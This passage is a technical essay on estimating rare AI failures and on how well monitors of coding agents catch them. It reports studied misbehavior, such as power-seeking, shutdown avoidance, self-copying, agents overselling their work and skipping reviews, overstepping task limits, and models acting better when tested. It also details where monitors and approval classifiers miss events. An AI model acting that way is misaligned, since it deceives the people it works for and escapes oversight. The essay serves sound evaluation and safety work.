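Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, such as the highest flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores belong to the Gumbel family, which makes the upper tail a straight line on a suitable scale. Their method has five steps:

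1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of m test queries and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p).
2. Take the ten highest scores. For the i-th highest, estimate the share S of all queries that score at least as high as i / (m + 1).
3. Fit a straight line to the ten points by least squares: ln S = aψ + b.
4. For n queries in use, set S to 1/n and solve for the score: ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a.
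5. Convert the score back to a probability: p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

(Their paper prints the formula in step 4 with the wrong sign for b. It also leaves out the estimate of S in step 2, which Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out from one of its graphs.)

Suppose a test has 999 queries. The riskiest has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 and the tenth riskiest 1 in a million, so sampling one reply to each query would almost certainly not show the behavior. To keep the arithmetic short, this example fits the line through these two points only. The two queries have scores of −2.220 and −2.626 and ln S values of −6.908 and −4.605, which gives a = −5.68 and b = −19.52. For 100,000 queries, ln n is 11.51, so the forecast score is −1.41 and the forecast probability is 1.7%.

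| Share of queries at least this risky | Elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1 in 1 million | 6.5% | forecast |
| 1 in 10 million | 16% | forecast |

The forecast is sensitive to a few queries. If the riskiest test query had an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000 instead, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.03%, about 50 times lower. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

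### Errors and their direction

To score the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each behavior and split them into small test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and larger sets that represented real use. Their baseline, the log-normal method, fits a normal curve to all the test scores, so it extrapolates from typical queries instead of extreme ones.

The misuse experiments covered instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly with versions of Claude 3 and 3.5. The experiments on misaligned actions gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 107 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 41 were about seeking power, and the rest were about the model avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. In one power-seeking question, a government agency asks for help, and the model can either analyze data for existing policies or design new ones that reshape the agency. In these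 experiments, 100,000 different system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) served as the queries, and the elicitation probability was the chance that the model chose the misaligned answer.

The table gives the average log error, the absolute difference between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and the true value. An error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

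| Forecast | Extrapolation | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse, behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse, aggregate risk (1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions, worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions, behavior frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The extrapolation clearly beats the baseline, but its average error is 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. For worst-query risk in the misuse experiments, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the other 28% must have been off by a factor of roughly 2,500 or more when averaged on a log scale.

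The errors for misaligned actions are small partly because some system prompts already made the misaligned answer likely during testing, which left its probability little room to rise. When no test prompt had raised the probability of that answer above 50%, which is when a developer needs a forecast, the error was 0.19, against 0.28 for the baseline. The two methods did about equally well on averages over ten questions at a time.

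Most of the extrapolation's errors were overestimates. It was too low in 34% of the misuse forecasts of worst-query risk and 24% of the forecasts for single misaligned-action questions, compared with 72% and about 90% for the baseline. Schwarzer and Niekum explain that the extrapolation tends to overestimate because the highest test score is on average rarer than the method assumes, which tilts the line toward high forecasts.

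In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 full replies per query and counted a reply as useful if it contained a key term. When the highest elicitation probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in the larger set, the method forecast that it would exceed 50% in 75% of cases. This recall means little without the false-positive rate, especially because the method tends to overestimate.

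They also tested whether the forecasts helped in choosing between a cheap model and an expensive one to generate attacks within a fixed budget. Choosing by forecast gave the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always using the model that was more often the better choice.

### Importance sampling

Extrapolation needs elicitation probabilities, and sampling ordinary replies is a slow way to measure small ones. Importance sampling is faster. The tester draws replies from an altered model that fails often, then gives each reply a weight to correct for the alteration. Write p(x) for the probability of reply x under the original model and q(x) for its probability under the altered one. Let h(x) be 1 if a judge calls the reply harmful and 0 if not. With k replies drawn from the altered model,

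estimated failure probability = (1/k) × sum of h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 times and the altered model gives the same reply half the time. Each harmful reply has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. Of 100 replies from the altered model, about 50 are harmful, so their weights add up to about 0.01. Dividing by 100 gives about 0.0001, the original model's rate. Sampling the original model directly would take tens of thousands of replies to get close.

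The estimate is right on average as long as the altered model can produce every harmful reply that the original can, but it can still be wrong in nearly every test. Suppose the original model gives two kinds of harmful reply, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the altered model gives the second kind only once in 100,000 replies. The true total is 0.0002. In 99% of tests with 1,000 replies, the second kind never appears and the estimate is about 0.0001. In the remaining 1%, it appears with a weight of 10 and the estimate is about 0.01, or 50 times too high.

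### Tests against brute force

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to five open models and 313 harmful requests. They first used ordinary sampling to draw 10,000 replies to each request. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its single most likely reply. Over 10,000 sampled replies, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five by this measure, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

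Angell and colleagues built the altered model by adding a vector to the original model's internal activations that makes it less likely to refuse. They then tuned the vector's strength and how much of the original model to mix back in, so that the weights would vary less. With 1,000 replies per request, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary replies. They put the overall saving at 10 to 20 times.

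Their check is convincing for probabilities of around 1 in 1,000 and above. Ten thousand samples can easily miss a reply with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the researchers left out the requests for which brute-force sampling produced no harmful reply. A request with a true probability of 1 in 100,000 would be included only if the sampling happened to produce a harmful reply, and the brute-force figure would then be at least ten times too high. Some of the researchers' estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which is too low to confirm in practice by ordinary sampling.

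Pernice and Aranguri reported a larger saving in a 2026 post, *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*. They start with Qwen 3 4B and a version of it whose tendency to refuse has been removed. At each token they mix the two models' raw scores, giving the original model a weight of α and the modified one the rest. They measure how often the mixture complies with a harmful request at values of α where compliance is fairly common, then fit a straight line to the logarithm of the rate. If the mixture complies 10% of the time at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.7, extending the line to α = 1, the original model, gives a rate of 1 in 100,000.

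The researchers checked their method against 100,000 replies from the original model to each of 200 harmful requests. Among the requests that got no harmful reply in 100 tries, they measured how well each method separated those that got at least one in all 100,000 from those that got none. Their method needed up to 30 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling to reach the same AUROC.

AUROC measures only ranking, so the 30-fold saving doesn't apply to estimating how often the model fails. The method also beat importance sampling, but Pernice and Aranguri sampled from the fully altered model, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues used to keep the importance weights stable.

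*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, ICML 2026) applies a method from statistical physics to a model that writes simple children's stories. The rare event is a story that scores as very hard to read. The method repeatedly cuts a story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that favors high difficulty scores. It then reweights the results to undo that bias. The paper compares these results with about 4 million stories the model generated in the ordinary way, using a similar amount of computing.

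Dorman and colleagues' estimates extended to probabilities orders of magnitude below anything in the ordinary sample, where there was nothing to check them against. Doubling the length of the runs changed some of the most extreme estimates by almost 100%. They conclude that these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude, which seems reasonable.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest validation so far. They retrain a copy of the model to produce the event more often, and they tested this method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as rare as 1 in a billion. For the rarest events in their simplest setting, it was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the retraining. On the small model GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates for events rarer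 than 1 in 10 million were typically within a factor of 16. When they ran Dorman and colleagues' method on events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, it never found one. The results show that the arithmetic works, but because most of these events are harmless by design, they don't show that anyone can find every route to a dangerous act.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid the altered model. They pause the original model partway through its replies, copy the partial replies that seem most likely to end in harm, and drop some of the others. If they replace one partial reply with ten copies, each copy gets a tenth of that reply's weight, so the estimate stays right on average. Since all the text comes from the original model, they can reuse the same replies if the definition of harm changes.

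### Why squared error fails for tiny probabilities

Comparing such methods requires scoring their estimates. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods on events whose true probabilities were known. The task was to estimate how often each of three small models, given random text, would rank a particular token as the most likely next one. They chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and measured these probabilities by running about 4.3 billion samples. Each method was limited to 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these events even once.

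Squared error would have made the contest meaningless because it can give nearly the same score to a huge relative error and a small one. If the true probability is 1 in a billion, an estimate of 1 in a million is too high by a factor of 1,000, and its squared error is about 10⁻¹². An estimate of 11 in a million has about the same squared error when the true probability is 10 in a million, though it is only 10% too high.

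Wu and Hilton chose the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate q:

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

| Size of the error | Loss if the estimate is too high | Loss if it is too low |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Factor of 10 | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| Factor of 100 | 3.6 | 94.4 |

The loss penalizes underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, which suits safety work. Unlike the extra log penalty used for OpenAI's forecasts, this loss doesn't shrink as the event gets rarer, so common events can't dominate the average.

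The Itakura–Saito loss is also proper, so forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting the mean of their beliefs about the probability. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a billion. The mean is about 5 in a million. Squared error on a log scale, which penalizes over- and underestimates by the same factor equally, is instead minimized by reporting 1 in 10 million. Over a million tasks, the forecaster expects about 5 failures, but the log-scale estimate implies 0.1. The log errors that Jones and colleagues report therefore favor forecasts that are too low for predicting the expected number of failures.

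The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, and importance sampling gives zero whenever it finds no failure. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Importance sampling then had the lowest loss. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those true probabilities in practice. They propose a family of losses that stay finite at zero and have a setting for how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. In their experiments, changing this setting changed which method had the lowest loss, because one of the leading methods tended to overestimate.

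### When the assumptions fail

Extrapolation assumes that the tail keeps its shape beyond the test. Schwarzer and Niekum checked this on real user prompts marked as toxic, using the chance that a reply begins with an offensive word as the elicitation probability. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. This is a serious result because the original study's forecasts tended to be too high, which is more reassuring, even though they extrapolated much further.

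A forecast can fail because a rare kind of query never appeared in testing. If 1 query in 10,000 is of a kind that the model handles badly, a test of 1,000 queries will miss that kind about 90% of the time, while a million queries in use will include about 100 of them. The test scores would lie on a straight line and show no sign of the problem. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst cases become easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this training cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60.

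Test queries also have to resemble real use, because small differences in wording can greatly change the risk. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request, the worst rewording raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply from about 1 in a million to 19%. They then accurately forecast the risk of unseen queries from 30% of the rewordings, but they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both groups. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate prompts from an explicit mathematical distribution and find that the estimated probability of extreme behavior, such as endlessly long replies, varies substantially with the distribution chosen. They present their figures as a common measure for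 comparing models, not as rates to expect in use.

Errors in judging which replies are harmful can ruin an estimate even if everything else is right. False alarms inflate the estimated rate under ordinary sampling, as they could with OpenAI's graders, and importance sampling can make this worse. In the earlier example, the altered model gives harmless replies half as often as the original, so each harmless reply has a weight of about 2. Wrongly flagging one of them in a sample of 1,000 replies adds 0.002 to the estimate, which is 20 times the true probability. A search for extreme cases also tends to find ones where the measure fails. For example, many of the "hard to read" stories that Dorman and colleagues found were strings of one repeated syllable.

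None of these methods corrects for a model that behaves better when it recognizes a test. Such a model's elicitation probabilities would be low on every test query, and collecting more of them would only make the wrong forecast look more precise. Importance sampling has the same weakness, because its weights use the original model's probabilities on the test query. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the probability of catastrophe over a range of inputs wide enough to include anything the model might encounter in use. That would require a definition of catastrophe so strict that no model could satisfy it by accident. Their experiments also involve only single tokens.

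### What could prove such a forecast wrong

Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of at most three orders of magnitude, and they used held-out queries instead of real use. Extrapolating from a million test queries to 10 billion in real use would span four orders of magnitude. However, early use can still contradict a forecast about unseen behavior.

If a forecast of one failure in 10 million tasks is correct, the first million tasks should produce 0.1 failures on average. One failure would be weak evidence that the forecast is too low, because it would happen about 9% of the time, but two or more would happen only 0.5% of the time. Showing that the forecast is too high would take the 30 million clean tasks mentioned at the start, or 60 million if the company's monitor catches only half the failures. These figures assume that failures are independent.

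A single query can be strong evidence against a forecast of worst-query risk. In the earlier example, the line reaches an elicitation probability of 50% at about 1 query in 2.4 billion. If one of the first 100,000 queries in use elicited the behavior half the time, the forecast would almost certainly be wrong, because under the forecast the chance of that is about 1 in 24,000. One harmful reply wouldn't be enough to show this, so the evaluator would have to run the same query many times and measure how often it elicits the behavior. The evaluator should also do this for a random sample of queries, not just those that caused trouble.

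## Monitoring coding agents in real use: scoring with few confirmed events

Failures in early use can prove a forecast wrong only if someone notices them. AI companies now have language models search the work of their own coding agents for such failures. These monitors can read millions of trajectories, but people can check only a tiny share, so it is hard to tell how many dangerous acts the monitors miss.

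### OpenAI's internal monitor

In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents its staff use. The monitor reads everything an agent saw and did, including its reasoning, and by then ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking. Over five months it processed tens of millions of trajectories and raised moderate-severity alerts on about 1,000 conversations, IT Brief UK reports. Many of those conversations came from OpenAI's own tests. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which covers behavior such as coherent scheming.

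If the monitor read 10 million independent trajectories, the rule of three puts the rate of highest-level alerts below 3 in 10 million. The rate of actual scheming could be higher, because the monitor may not recognize it. If the monitor's recall were 10%, the upper limit on the scheming rate would be ten times as high, or 3 in 1 million. Nobody can measure recall on real scheming without a confirmed case.

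OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported on their own. Employees report the misbehavior they notice, which is probably also what a monitor catches most easily, so this is weaker evidence of high recall than it would be if they reported a random sample of all misbehavior.

Suppose agents misbehave 1,000 times, 100 times obviously and 900 times subtly. The monitor catches every obvious case and 10% of the subtle ones, so its recall is 190 / 1,000, or 19%. If employees report 20 cases, all of them obvious, the monitor will have caught all 20, and its recall measured on those reports will be 100%.

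The number of reports also limits how precisely recall can be estimated. If a monitor catches all n cases in a random sample of events, the 95% lower limit on its recall is 0.05^(1/n), which is 55% for 5 cases and 86% for 20.

### How many events could the monitor have missed?

As with card payments, estimating recall requires checking some cases that got no alert. Suppose a monitor reads 10 million trajectories and raises 1,000 alerts, of which reviewers confirm 300. The reviewers then check 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged trajectories and find no dangerous ones. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the unflagged trajectories could be dangerous, or about 10,000 missed events. Recall could be anywhere from 300 / 10,300, or 3%, to 100%.

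| Unflagged trajectories checked, all harmless | Missed events, at most | Recall, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 10,000 | 3% |
| 30,000 | 1,000 | 23% |
| 100,000 | 300 | 50% |
| 900,000 | 33 | 90% |

Few companies could carry out as many checks as the last two rows require. Anthropic's monitoring passes about 50 trajectories a week to human reviewers, according to ai.rud.is (2026), a website that summarized the company's August 2026 risk report. At that pace, 100,000 checks would take about 38 years.

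Finding one event among the 3,000 would also leave recall very uncertain. The best estimate would be about 3,300 missed events, but the 95% interval would run from 84 to about 18,600, so recall could be anywhere from 2% to 78%.

### Sampling unflagged cases by risk score

If the monitor's scores are informative, many of the missed events will lie just below the alert threshold. Reviewers can find them faster by checking a larger share of the trajectories in that range, a method called stratified sampling. Suppose they divide their 3,000 checks between two groups of trajectories.

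| Unflagged trajectories | Number | Checked | Events found | Estimated missed events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 10,000 | 2,000 | 30 | 150 |
| All others | 9,989,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0, but possibly up to 30,000 |

Reviewers checked one in five of the high-scoring trajectories, so each event they found there counts as five. The estimate of 150 missed events has a 95% margin of error of about 48, so the monitor missed at least about 100 events and its recall is at most about 75%. A simple random sample of 3,000 trajectories would have had a 96% chance of containing none of those 150 events.

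However, the lower limit on recall falls. The reviewers can't rule out 30,000 missed events in the other trajectories because they check only 1,000 of them, so recall could be as low as 1%. A single event found in those checks would count as 9,989 events and cut the estimated recall from 67% to 3%.

Raising the lower limit on recall without many more checks requires an assumption about the low-scoring trajectories. If trajectories in the large group are at least 1,000 times less likely to be dangerous than those in the small group, the large group contains at most about 150 missed events, and recall is at least roughly 50%. The 1,000 clean checks are too few to confirm this assumption, which would take about 200,000.

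To estimate the total number of missed events as precisely as possible, a team should divide its checks among the groups roughly in proportion to each group's size times the square root of its event rate. Under the assumption above, the large group is 1,000 times bigger than the small one and the square root of its event rate is about 32 times smaller, so it should get 97% of the checks. A team that mainly wants to find missed events and learn from them should instead concentrate its checks on the high scores.

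Neither plan works well if the monitor gives very low scores to a whole kind of dangerous act. Ranking the same trajectories with a different monitor, or by whether the user complained, may bring some of those acts to the top.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Teams that can't pay people to read thousands of trajectories often have a language model label them. The share it flags, a, includes both real events and false alarms:

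a = πR + (1 − π)F

Here π is the base rate, and R and F are the judge's recall and false-positive rate. Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

π = (a − F) / (R − F)

The correction works well for common events, but for rare ones it subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in F can make the estimated base rate badly wrong. The table shows the estimate for a judge with 80% recall when the true F is 1.0% and the evaluator has measured it as 0.9%, 1.0% or 1.1%.

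| True base rate | Share flagged | Estimate if F = 0.9% | If F = 1.0% | If F = 1.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.9% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 9.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.079% | 0.23% | 0.10% | −0.03% |

In the second row the base rate is a tenth of the false-positive rate, and an error of 0.1 percentage points either doubles the estimate or makes it negative. To show that the base rate is above zero, the evaluator would need to measure F on about 63,000 harmless trajectories. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the evaluator would need over 6 million.

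It is much cheaper to have people check a sample of the flagged cases. The share that turn out to be real is the judge's precision, and

π = a × precision / R

In the second row, precision is 7.4%, so 500 checks would confirm about 37 events. That is enough to estimate the base rate to within about a third, if R is right. R still has to be estimated from known events, and a judge that finds planted cases easily may do worse on real ones.

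### Two studies of real sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published by the research group Transluce in August 2026, estimates how often coding agents misbehave in ordinary use. Transluce had Claude Opus 5 judge about 8,600 transcripts, some from the public collection SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own staff. The judge looked for overselling, in which an agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is, and "monitor evasion", in which an agent weakens or skips a review of its work without the user's permission.

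| Share of sessions | SWE-chat | Transluce's staff |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling, all cases | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Overselling, severe cases | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Monitor evasion, all cases | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Monitor evasion, severe cases | 1.9% | 0.0% |

A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live. Overselling is 19 times as common on SWE-chat when milder cases are also counted.

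Transluce worked hardest to avoid false alarms among the severe cases. Its researchers tried the judge's instructions on 100 random sessions, read the cases it called severe, and had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against every severe verdict. Only a comparison with a small hand-labeled set could reveal severe cases that the judge had missed. If the judge caught only half of the severe cases, the true rate of severe evasion on SWE-chat was nearly 4%.

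Transluce gives no precision or recall for the finished judge, but the staff sessions help bound its false-positive rate. The judge flagged at most one severe case of evasion in 3,671 of them. Even if that case was a mistake, the false-positive rate on such sessions is probably below 0.13%. SWE-chat may contain more hard negatives, but the rate there would have to be about 15 times that limit to explain the whole 1.9%, so most of the severe cases in SWE-chat are probably real.

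It is less clear how well the 1.9% applies to other users. One person's sessions supplied 41 of the roughly 95 severe cases, possibly because that person's explicit review rules gave agents more to break. Many other sessions required no review, so they couldn't contain evasion. Sessions from one user also aren't independent, so the true margin of error is probably several times wider than the usual formula gives.

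Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, measured precision directly. They used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 real sessions, including many from SWE-chat, and it flagged 29,896 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. A second pass by the same model rejected almost half of them as unsupported by the conversation, leaving 16,118. Two experts then checked 200 of those and judged 93% genuine, with a 95% interval of 89% to 96%.

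The evidence on missed episodes is weaker. Annotators read 30 sessions and rated the model's coverage 1.77 on average, where 2 meant it had found every valid episode. This rating can't be read as 88% recall, because a 1 can stand for any partly complete set. The sample is also small, since 30 typical sessions would contain only about two dozen episodes.

Judging how severe an episode was proved harder than judging whether it was real. Two researchers labeling 100 episodes agreed on the severity of the damage 71% of the time, and GPT-5.4 matched their final answer 64% of the time. Counting dangerous acts depends on this judgment of severity. Like OpenAI's employee reports, the study also misses whatever developers didn't notice or mention.

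### ScopeJudge: expert labels for every action

Experts can label every case if the data set is small enough, as in *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026). The agents look for security flaws in computer systems, and each task sets limits, such as a server the agent must not touch. Five professional security testers labeled all 4,897 tool calls in 100 trajectories, and the majority decided whether a call broke the limits. Because every call has a label, recall doesn't depend on which cases a monitor flagged.

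About 377 of the calls, or 7.7%, were violations. Caldwell and colleagues kept this rate instead of adding violations, so that precision would be realistic. But they designed the tasks to tempt agents into breaking the limits, so the rate in ordinary work is probably much lower.

The experts' agreement also needs a chance baseline. Two graders who each flagged 7.7% of calls at random would agree 86% of the time, because both would usually choose "harmless". Kappa corrects for this:

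κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The experts' kappa was 0.64, which corresponds to any two of them agreeing on about 95% of calls on average. All five agreed on all but 11.9% of the calls, or about 580, which is more than the number of violations. When Caldwell and colleagues scored each expert against the majority of the other four, the average F1 was 0.78. Some of an AI judge's apparent mistakes will therefore be on calls where experts also disagree.

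The best F1 among eight AI judges was 0.66. The table shows the two setups that Caldwell and colleagues recommend, one for limited budgets and one for high-stakes work. The last two columns are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Judge and its information | Recall | Precision at 7.7% violations | False-positive rate | Precision at 0.1% violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, user's request and earlier calls | 87% | 50% | 7.2% | 1.2% |
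| Claude Opus 4.8, user's request only | 94% | 39% | 12.5% | 0.7% |

Judges given only a general policy, without the user's request, had a median recall of 0.5%, because the same call can be allowed in one task and forbidden in another.

These figures have no confidence intervals because each judge ran only once. The 377 violations also come from 100 trajectories, so they carry less information than 377 independent events would.

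### Claude Code's auto mode: 52 real events

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier reviews risky actions before they run and blocks the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates from three data sets.

| Test data | Actions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
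| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 17% missed |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", and the company deserves credit for publishing a figure so much worse than the synthetic one. But the figure is based on only about nine misses, and its 95% interval runs from 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so this sample also excludes actions that nobody noticed.

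If 1 in 1,000 of the actions the classifier reviews were dangerous, about 17% of its blocks would be correct. At 1 in 10,000, about 2% would be. A high share of wrong blocks is more tolerable than a high share of false alerts sent to an analyst, because a wrongly blocked agent usually tries another way. Anthropic's system brings in the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

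When evaluators plant dangerous events, they know how many there are to catch. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers did coding work with the agent, and each saw one request to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). This is strong evidence that auto mode's classifier catches more than people who click through approval requests, but weaker evidence about the share of dangerous commands it would catch in real use, where the danger is often less clear.

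The same report describes synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. Auto mode's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, since the attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted.

An outside test produced a far higher miss rate. *Measuring the Permission Gate* used 128 tasks with deliberately ambiguous limits, such as a vague request to clean up old files. Of the 142 actions that went too far, auto mode stopped 27 and missed 115, or 81%, according to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review*. Judging by the published rates, 51 of the misses never reached the classifier, because auto mode allows some kinds of action without review. The classifier missed 70% of the overreaching actions it did review.

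The 17% and the 81% can both be correct because they describe different sets of events. Neither is the miss rate in ordinary use, which depends on how often real requests are as ambiguous as those in the outside test.

### What outsiders could verify

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low. An appendix covers how the company monitors its staff's use of the models and how it tested that monitoring. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of the argument in October.

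In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards were good. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples missing from the public version. These examples made the monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did. With only a written report, the reviewers couldn't relabel alerts or randomly sample unflagged trajectories, so they couldn't estimate recall themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but METR says the company redacted nothing and that the conclusions didn't change during its checks.

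Outsiders can also check how much of the traffic a monitor covers. At Anthropic, about half of the text that agents process reaches the monitor at some point, according to ai.rud.is. If dangerous acts are equally common in the other half, a monitor that catches 80% of the dangerous acts in the text it receives catches only 40% of all dangerous acts.

One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks examining the code and settings of OpenAI's monitor for its internal agents. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the monitor had covered roughly 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic up to July 21, although OpenAI had claimed in March that it covered 99.9% of coding traffic.

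Researchers without access to a company's logs can test monitors on public data. METR (2025) released 10,919 labeled transcripts of agents doing software and research tasks because no public collection of realistic, labeled misbehavior existed. Such data can show which kinds of misbehavior a monitor catches, but not how many cases it misses in a company's traffic. To estimate that number, outsiders would need to randomly sample unflagged trajectories from the company's logs and label them without seeing the monitor's scores.
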